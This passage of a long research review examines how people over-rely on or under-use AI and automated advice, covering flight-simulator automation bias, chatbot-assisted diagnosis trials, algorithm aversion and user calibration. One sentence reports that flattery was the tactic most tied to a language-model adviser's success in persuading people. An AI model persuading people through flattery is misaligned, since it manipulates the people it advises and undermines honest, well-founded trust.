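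The students relied on the program too much even though they underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, but on average they guessed that it had announced about 81%. Skitka found that students who felt the program relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

### Software that advises doctors

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields, focusing on software that advises doctors. Most research found that such software improved decisions overall, but incorrect advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong alone would get about 25 wrong with incorrect advice.

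The software in that review predated chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with a chatbot in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the study had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult ordinary reference works as well as suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group could see unaltered suggestions, while the other could see suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians didn't have to use the suggestions, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

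Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant belonged to then graded the reasoning. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group also named the right diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second. These scores cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If those errors didn't lower scores on the other three, the adjusted loss averaged about 28 points on the cases with errors.

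GPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters little here because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after taking the course. The course may have helped, but the trial can't show how much because everyone had taken it. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests one way to reduce the bias.

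### Whether the source matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that the trial shows the effect of bad information, which could mislead doctors whatever its source. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose because of a textbook misprint hasn't shown special deference to textbooks. Both groups in the trial had access to the chatbot, so it compared good advice with bad advice and did not compare AI with another adviser.

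To separate the two readings, researchers would need two more groups of physicians. Both would read the same suggestions word for word, with the same errors in one group, but attributed to a senior colleague instead of the chatbot. If the errors again lowered scores by 14 points, the reply would be right. If they lowered scores by only five, the other nine points would be due to the physicians' belief that the advice came from AI. Patients would be harmed in both cases, but only the second result would show that doctors trust AI more than other sources.

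The closest study to this comparison is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In one experiment the adviser was either a language model or another participant. People followed the model 83% of the time and the human 65%. This suggests that AI has an advantage over human advisers, but each adviser made its own arguments, so the model may simply have argued better.

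Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed advice 67% of the time from a model that had always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. When they didn't see the correct answers, they followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time, so they had learned nothing useful about either. Participants also had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against, because the questions were so hard that students in a pretest got only 47% right, about the same as guessing. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness is in a similar position, and may never learn whether the answer was right.

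### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required people to give an answer, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) let them decline. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that few texts mention, so that a language model would probably make something up. Only some participants could consult the model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost all of the questions wrong.

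In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. Because the model had sometimes failed to respond, the researchers repeated the experiment with saved answers from the model. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with it. The later experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for "I don't know". In the fourth and fifth experiments, a reminder of these payments appeared with every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer also appeared automatically.

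| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three experiments, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% right with it. They answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they would have got right alone.

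Participants in the third experiment also rated their confidence. Unpaid participants without AI rated it at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with AI rated it at 75.9 but got 10% right. Unlike Skitka's students, they overestimated the advice, or at least the answers they took from it.

Payment helped somewhat. In the third experiment, people who stood to win or lose money consulted the AI on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those who didn't. In all three experiments that tested payment, paid participants with AI got more answers right than unpaid ones. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, rather than their ability. But most of AI's effect remained. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong,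 and lost about 36 cents over six questions. Those without it got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost about three cents. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on saying "I don't know", but none of the three experiments showed this.

The researchers chose questions for the AI to get wrong and didn't tell the participants. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right has some reason to trust it on another film question. People without AI got only 27.5% right, so participants would have done better by following the AI if it had been right even a third of the time. When the researchers gave the same questions to three leading models, all three failed the one about Monica's vehicle but often got the others right. The experiments show what happens when people trust AI as much as usual on a task where it is much worse than usual. They don't show whether people also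 stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is mostly good, or whether that would do any harm.

### Saved effort and fluent wording

One explanation for overreliance is that checking takes work. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts and may see no reason to scan the instruments if they expect the computer to be right. She and her colleagues also compared the computer to a teammate, because people tend to try less hard when they share a task. Paid participants in the film experiments used AI less, which fits this explanation, since money gave them a reason to do the work themselves.

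The evidence from the flight simulator is less clear. Students with the program reported as much effort and difficulty as students without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that would expose an error and make the error anyway. Because these people did check, laziness alone can't explain their mistakes.

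Chatbots also put their answers in confident prose, which may persuade people more than a warning light does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model changed people's answers much more often than a single line giving the model's answer did. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

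In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, and they earned money for judging correctly whether each answer was right. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Another group of 25 also saw an explanation, written by a language model, that argued for each answer.

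The explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%. The accuracy figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from about 53% to 58%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the five-point difference could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that fluent arguments persuade people of true answers than that they persuade people of false ones.

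### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever number one sees, even when it is wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied it in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system, so its mistakes were real. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the set.

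The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (weight 0.44). An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would therefore end up at about 29%. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one. Some of this movement is sensible, because averaging two independent estimates often improves accuracy. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was wrong, though less far.

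The effect on accuracy depends on the measure. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The researchers also counted how often experts changed their minds about whether a sample was above 25% tumour cells, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert switched from right to wrong after seeing wrong AI advice. In 29, an expert switched from wrong to right after seeing correct advice.

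Both results can be true because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of the cutoff for testing. Suppose a sample has 22% tumour cells, which is too few for testing. An expert who first estimates 10%, sees the AI's estimate of 30% and settles on 26% has cut her error from 12 points to four, but she now sends an unsuitable sample for testing. The test could then miss a mutation, which could lead to the wrong treatment.

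The 7% also looks small partly because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, whereas Skitka's 65% is a share of wrong instructions only. According to Rosbach and colleagues, earlier medical studies that counted harmful switches found rates of 6% to 11%.

Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common (there were 19 with a time limit and 19 without), but it raised the average error in those cases from 19 to 28 points. Goddard and colleagues also list time constraints, workload and task complexity among the conditions that affect automation bias. However, the 38 harmful switches are a small sample. No group of experts did the task twice without AI, so some of the switches may have been ordinary inconsistency, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

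The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar result from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they made errors on most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

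### What people do after seeing errors

If people lost trust quickly after seeing an AI fail, overreliance would soon correct itself. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how much trust people lose. They had 577 Americans watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each one it drew correctly.

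People bid 27 cents on average after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as before, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. The actual bids were lower, perhaps because people disliked the risk or doubted that they could write good instructions. But they fell much more slowly than the tool's success rate. If they had fallen in proportion, people would have bid 15 cents after five failures.

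Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to reduce bids more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Someone who sees a human assistant fail at a simple task would normally expect trouble with harder ones, but participants seem mostly to have counted the AI's failures regardless of difficulty. That may be reasonable with AI, which can do well at hard tasks and badly at easy ones, though it gives people no way to predict which task will go wrong next.

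### From planted errors to real error rates

Most of these experiments made the AI wrong far more often than a useful product would be. Its advice was wrong in three of six cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in half of the problems that Palod and colleagues set, and almost always in the film experiments. Planted errors show how susceptible people are to wrong advice. Estimating the net harm or benefit also requires knowing how often the AI is wrong in practice and how much it helps when it is right.

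Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Let g be the gain in accuracy when the AI is right, and d the loss when it is wrong, both compared with people working without it. The net change in accuracy per case, N, is then:

N = (1 − e)g − ed

Skitka's flight experiment allows a full calculation because half of the students had no program. On the 88 events where the program worked, students with it got 83.03 right on average, and students without it got 71.85. The gain was 11.18 events, so g is 11.18 ÷ 88, or about 0.127. On the 12 events where the program failed, students with it got 5.64 right on average, and students without it got 11.83. The loss was 6.19 events, so d is 6.19 ÷ 12, or about 0.516. At this 12% failure rate, students with the program still got about five more events right out of 100 (11.18 − 6.19).

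The next table keeps g and d the same and varies how often the program fails.

| Program's error rate | Events gained per 100 | Events lost per 100 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 | 1.0 | +11.4 |
| 12% | 11.2 | 6.2 | +5.0 |
| 20% | 10.2 | 10.3 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 25.8 | −19.4 |

The same people, with the same tendency to follow wrong advice, do better with the program than without it when it is wrong on 2% of events, and much worse when it is wrong on half. The break-even error rate is g ÷ (g + d), or just under 20%. An experiment that plants errors in half of the cases will therefore tend to show a large loss, even if its participants would benefit from the product in ordinary use.

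The physicians' trial provides data for only part of this calculation. If flawed advice lowered the score by about 28 points in each affected case, a chatbot that erred in 5% of cases would lower the average score by 1.4 points compared with one that never erred. But no group worked without the chatbot, so g is unknown, and the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

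Susceptibility may also rise as error rates fall. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate systems make automation bias worse, because people who rarely see an error become less likely to catch the next one. In the worst case, students with the program in the flight experiment would get every event wrong when it failed. At an error rate of 2%, they would lose about two events in 100 but gain 12.5. At 12%, they would lose 11.8 and gain 11.2, so the benefit would disappear. Greater trust therefore lowers the error rate at which the system starts to do harm, but the system still helps if errors are rare enough.

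Planted errors may also differ from those real systems make. Students without the program got nearly all of the 12 critical events right, so almost every failure of the program could cause a mistake that students would otherwise have avoided. A real system may fail mostly on hard cases that people would also have got wrong, and following it would then add fewer mistakes. If it fails on cases that people find easy, as current AI systems sometimes do, following it could add as many mistakes as in the experiment.

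Like the earlier model of a single decision, the calculation counts all mistakes as equally serious. At an error rate of 2%, students with the program gain about 12 events for each one they lose, so the program would do net harm if the lost events were more than about 12 times as serious as the gained ones.

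## Experiments on ignoring right AI advice

Simple formulas beat expert judgement long before modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical rules outperformed people. A later analysis of 136 studies put the rules' average advantage at 10%. Experts who heard about such results tended not to believe them. Psychologists have since tested when people reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

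### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five such tests. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a real applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile that student had later reached among classmates. They then chose whether their pay for ten more predictions would depend on their own answers or on those of a statistical model built from the same kind of data. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

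Before choosing, one group saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions. Another group made 15 predictions and saw their own results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened in the other three studies that varied what people saw. In two of these, people ranked American states by airline passengers, and people's average error was nearly twice the model's.

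Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the people who saw the model do better were still significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results.

Confidence ratings help to explain why. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own gave ratings of 2.63 and 2.66. Their lower confidence in the model was reasonable, since it missed by about 23 percentiles on average. But their own predictions missed by about 27, and their confidence in themselves hardly changed. They misjudged how the two compared, and the earlier model of a single decision depends on that comparison.

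This seems to conflict with the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, in which people's bids for an AI drawing tool fell more slowly than its success rate. But those participants were pricing a tool, while Dietvorst's had to choose between a model and a person, usually themselves. Control may matter too, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

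### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithms. They gave everyone the same advice but told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read the advice (163 pounds, one pound below the truth) and guessed again. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

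Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163, and then moves to 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting the popularity of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting whether one stranger would like another. When Logg and her colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the last of these results, the researchers expected people to favour human advice.

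Differences in what participants had seen explain much of the disagreement. Logg's participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record. Dietvorst's participants who had seen no results either favoured the model or were about evenly split. People therefore seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, and less willing after they see it make mistakes.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whom it would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% chose it over their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment.

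Expertise makes people less receptive to advice. In one study, 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals answered business and political forecasting questions. The public gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Working doctors are in the situation most likely to make people resist an algorithm's advice, because they are experts, the alternative is their own judgement, and they see some of the software's mistakes.

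People can prefer algorithms to other people and still rely on them too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, some learned that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 people. They would have done best to adopt the estimate outright, with a weight of 1, but gave it 0.34. Others received one person's guess and gave it a weight of 0.24, which was closer to the best weight for that guess, about 0.5.

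People may have no general preference between humans and algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between the two in a range of settings split about equally. When they learn something about the algorithm, many shift towards it, but many do not.

### Doctors who scored below the AI

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

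The trial can't establish that the doctors ignored good advice. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 for its solo attempts, while the doctors wrote their own. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have received worse answers as a result. Refusal to use the chatbot doesn't explain the result, since all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used it.

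Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a better way of working with AI would help clinicians. Their 70 clinicians worked on the same cases under the same scoring scheme. A customised GPT-4 analysed each case, set out where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and criticised both analyses. One group of 27 saw the AI's opinion first. The other 43 answered alone, which gave a score without AI, and then asked the AI for a second opinion.

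| Arrangement | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4, 2023 trial | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Customised GPT-4, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Customised GPT-4, doctor's opinion first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |

The first row gives medians and the other two give averages. The last column is the doctors' improvement with AI divided by the difference between the AI's score and the doctors' score without AI. Everett and colleagues also give the AI's score as 90% in their summary, which would lower the last two shares to 67% and 47%. The differences between the two arrangements, and between doctors with AI and the AI alone, were small enough to be due to chance.

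The researchers credit the improvement over the 2023 trial to the customised system, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. That is plausible, but the trials tested different volunteers a year apart, and the later group had more experience with AI.

After a second opinion from the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, so taking the advice helped much more often than it hurt. But the doctors' diagnoses also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, compared with 3% when it gave its list first. When the AI has seen a doctor's diagnoses and agrees with them, its agreement may therefore not be independent confirmation.

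The largest of these experiments, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the right answer. They scored accuracy by how reliably the estimates ranked patients with a disease above patients without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's and radiologists' estimates would have scored 0.88, but on average the radiologists were no more accurate with the AI than without it.

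They didn't ignore it, since their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to these changes, which in terms of odds is:

Final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The AI's reading is ten times as likely if the patient has the disease as if she doesn't. If the two opinions were independent, both exponents should be 1, so the final odds would be 2.5, or a 71% chance. With the fitted exponents, the odds are about 0.54, and the radiologist reports only a 35% chance.

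The radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, and they also treated its estimates as independent of their own, which they weren't. Both were based on the same X-ray, so the radiologist's estimate already reflected some of the AI's evidence. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the two estimates correctly would have lowered them. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when they were confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when they were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

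Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should leave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has also called for separate roles. He described the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence", according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025).

### Measuring both errors in the same people

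Someone who follows every piece of advice accepts all the right advice and rejects none of the wrong advice. Someone who ignores it all does the reverse. To tell whether people rely on AI appropriately, researchers therefore need two rates:

Acceptance of right advice = right advice followed ÷ all right advice

Rejection of wrong advice = wrong advice rejected ÷ all wrong advice

A stricter version records each person's answer before the advice appears and counts only the cases where that answer differs from the advice. Otherwise, a doctor who had already reached the AI's diagnosis would be counted as having followed it.

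Comparing a single overall score with one baseline hides either overreliance or underreliance. Where answers are simply right or wrong, a person who follows wrong advice does no worse on that case than the AI alone, so if people with AI score below the AI, they must have rejected some right advice. A person who rejects right advice does no worse than she would have done without it, so if people with AI score below people without it, some must have followed wrong advice. The diagnostic trials' comparison with AI alone is therefore suited to detecting underreliance, and trials with planted errors, such as the one by Qazi and colleagues, to detecting overreliance.

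*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reported both rates for 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients, and most received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. GPT-4 itself made the errors in the advice. The table also includes the high school graduates who judged an AI's answers for Palod and colleagues. Its last two columns convert the rates into errors per 20 cases.

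| Participants and form of advice | AI right | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Errors from rejecting right advice | Errors from following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 10–19% | 25–31% | 1.5–2.8 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Radiologists, five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 12–25% | 63–80% | 1.6–3.3 | 4.4–5.6 |
| Radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 6–9% | 30% | 1.0–1.5 | 1.2 |
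| Graduates, answer only | 50% | 39% | 53% | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Graduates, answer with an explanation | 50% | 25% | 58% | 2.5 | 5.8 |

The table gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported results separately for advice with sound explanations and advice with flawed ones. For the ranked lists, the table counts only the top diagnosis.

In every row, the rate of overreliance (following wrong advice) was higher than the rate of underreliance (rejecting right advice). But the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning made about as many errors of each kind, because they received four times as much right advice as wrong. If the AI were 95% accurate, and they rejected 8% of its right advice and followed 30% of its wrong advice, they would make 7.6 errors per 100 cases through underreliance and 1.5 through overreliance. A more accurate AI therefore makes underreliance the more common error,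 unless people also become more willing to follow its advice.

Spitzer and colleagues counted radiologists as following the AI whenever their diagnosis matched its diagnosis, so some cases of "wrong advice followed" were mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. The format may also matter less than the table suggests. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, but the advice in that format was also right more often. The format's advantage persisted in an analysis that adjusted for this, but not when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The AI alone outscored every group of radiologists.

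### The average effect of combining people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. Values around 0.2 count as small and around 0.5 as medium.

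| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

People therefore usually did better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two alone. One set of experiments used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people reject right advice most often on the tasks where they most need it, because they can't tell that it is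 right.

Still, the people judging hotel reviews lost only four points by using the AI imperfectly, compared with the 18 they would have lost by not using it at all.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of the systems were much weaker than today's. Better systems outperform people on more tasks, so the −0.54 is probably more relevant now than the +0.46. The average effect was −0.27 when people chose among fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, although the second figure could be due to chance.

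Human judgement can still add to what AI provides. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that when researchers pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone. People and AI systems made different errors, which tended to cancel out. When a formula combines the diagnoses, no doctor has to decide whether to believe the AI, which is the step where much of the loss in the other experiments seems to arise.

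### Liability, habit and unused tools

Decisions in these experiments can't harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit. In a hospital, fear of being sued could push a doctor towards the AI or away from it. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists raise their estimates after seeing the AI's but never lower them, because missing a disease could bring a claim. The radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. But they were reading old cases, so the result doesn't show how they would act if they could be held responsible for a missed tumour.

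The diagnostic trials also lasted about an hour per doctor, which is too short for habits to form. Over several months, a doctor might learn which of the AI's answers to trust, or she might stop checking them. She might also give up on the system after seeing one bad mistake, as Dietvorst's participants did. In Everett and colleagues' study, the share of clinicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after the session, but these clinicians had volunteered for a study of AI.

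The largest omission from these experiments is probably doctors who never open the tool. Participants use it because the researchers ask them to, or see its advice without having to look for it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the customised system raised scores by ten points when the AI's opinion came first. If a hospital introduced that system and 40% of its doctors never used it, the average gain would fall to six points. The four points lost are twice the gap between the doctors who used the system and the AI alone. To measure this kind of underreliance, researchers would have to offer a tool to doctors at work and include those who never opened it in the results.

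## What people and forecasters believed, checked against results

A doctor's decision to use an AI tool depends on what she expects it to do. Researchers have asked people to predict what an AI system will get right, or how much time it will save, and then compared the predictions with the results. They can check forecasts of AI progress the same way over several years.

### Guessing what a model will get right

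Nobody can test a chatbot on every question before using it, so people infer its abilities from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 of these inferences for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in fields such as law, mathematics and logic.

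For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their expectations of the AI. According to a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the replies, a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change what people expect of an AI's arithmetic. This counts against the idea that people take any success as a sign of general ability, as did the voter who trusted Claude on polling hours because of a famous proof. But one trivia answer is much less impressive than a famous proof. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people did treat AI as a unified intelligence, even when the evidence suggested otherwise.

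Vafa and colleagues found that people misjudge how a model will do on questions that look related to ones it has already answered. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which positions footballers were playing after some of them swapped places. People then expected it to solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong. It also calculated how much of any extra income a household would spend, but failed at basic arithmetic. People who can do economics can usually add, so anyone who inferred that Llama-2 could add was reasoning as they would about a person.

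A better model can therefore give worse results in use. Suppose one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user has 100 questions of each type. If she sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, she gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets no errors. If she concludes that the second can do all mathematics, she gives it all 300 and gets 100 wrong answers. She also gets 100 more right answers, so she is worse off only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps.

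Vafa and colleagues tested whether stronger models mislead people more by scoring how well eight models' performance matched people's expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, compared with 0.466 for the worst model. When the scoring assumed a cautious user who would rely on a model only if she was 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score, but only by a tiny margin, 0.379 compared with 0.392 for the best model. The researchers also estimated people's expectations with a statistical model, based on answers from respondents who had judged an unnamed AI. The result is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more.

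The same replies suggest why people who use AI only for simple things may underestimate it. People rarely change their expectations of how well a model can do chemistry when it answers a basic question about colours correctly, but they are more likely to when it gets that question wrong. In general, the statistical model predicted that people would revise their expectations 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Someone who asks a chatbot only for recipes and spelling corrections may therefore learn almost nothing from its successes about what it can do at its best, and may underestimate it because of one silly mistake.

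### Confidence in individual answers

People also find it hard to tell which of a model's answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions along with a model's answers, most with explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Chatbot users don't normally see those probabilities.

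For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

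People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may account for some of this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so they included many the models were unsure about. The two models given these questions got only 50% and 55% right, so participants who expected a chatbot to be as reliable as usual would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

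*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Even a user who knew a model's confidence and matched it would therefore tend to overestimate the model on hard tasks, where she is least able to check the answer herself.

Seymour and colleagues watched 20 students at a London university use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Citations made Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy, although the students felt no need to check the citations. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they often blamed how they had phrased the request. People who blame themselves have no reason to think less of the system, which may partly explain why bids for an AI drawing tool fell much more slowly than its success rate in the experiment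 by Anthis and colleagues.

### Time saved on small tasks

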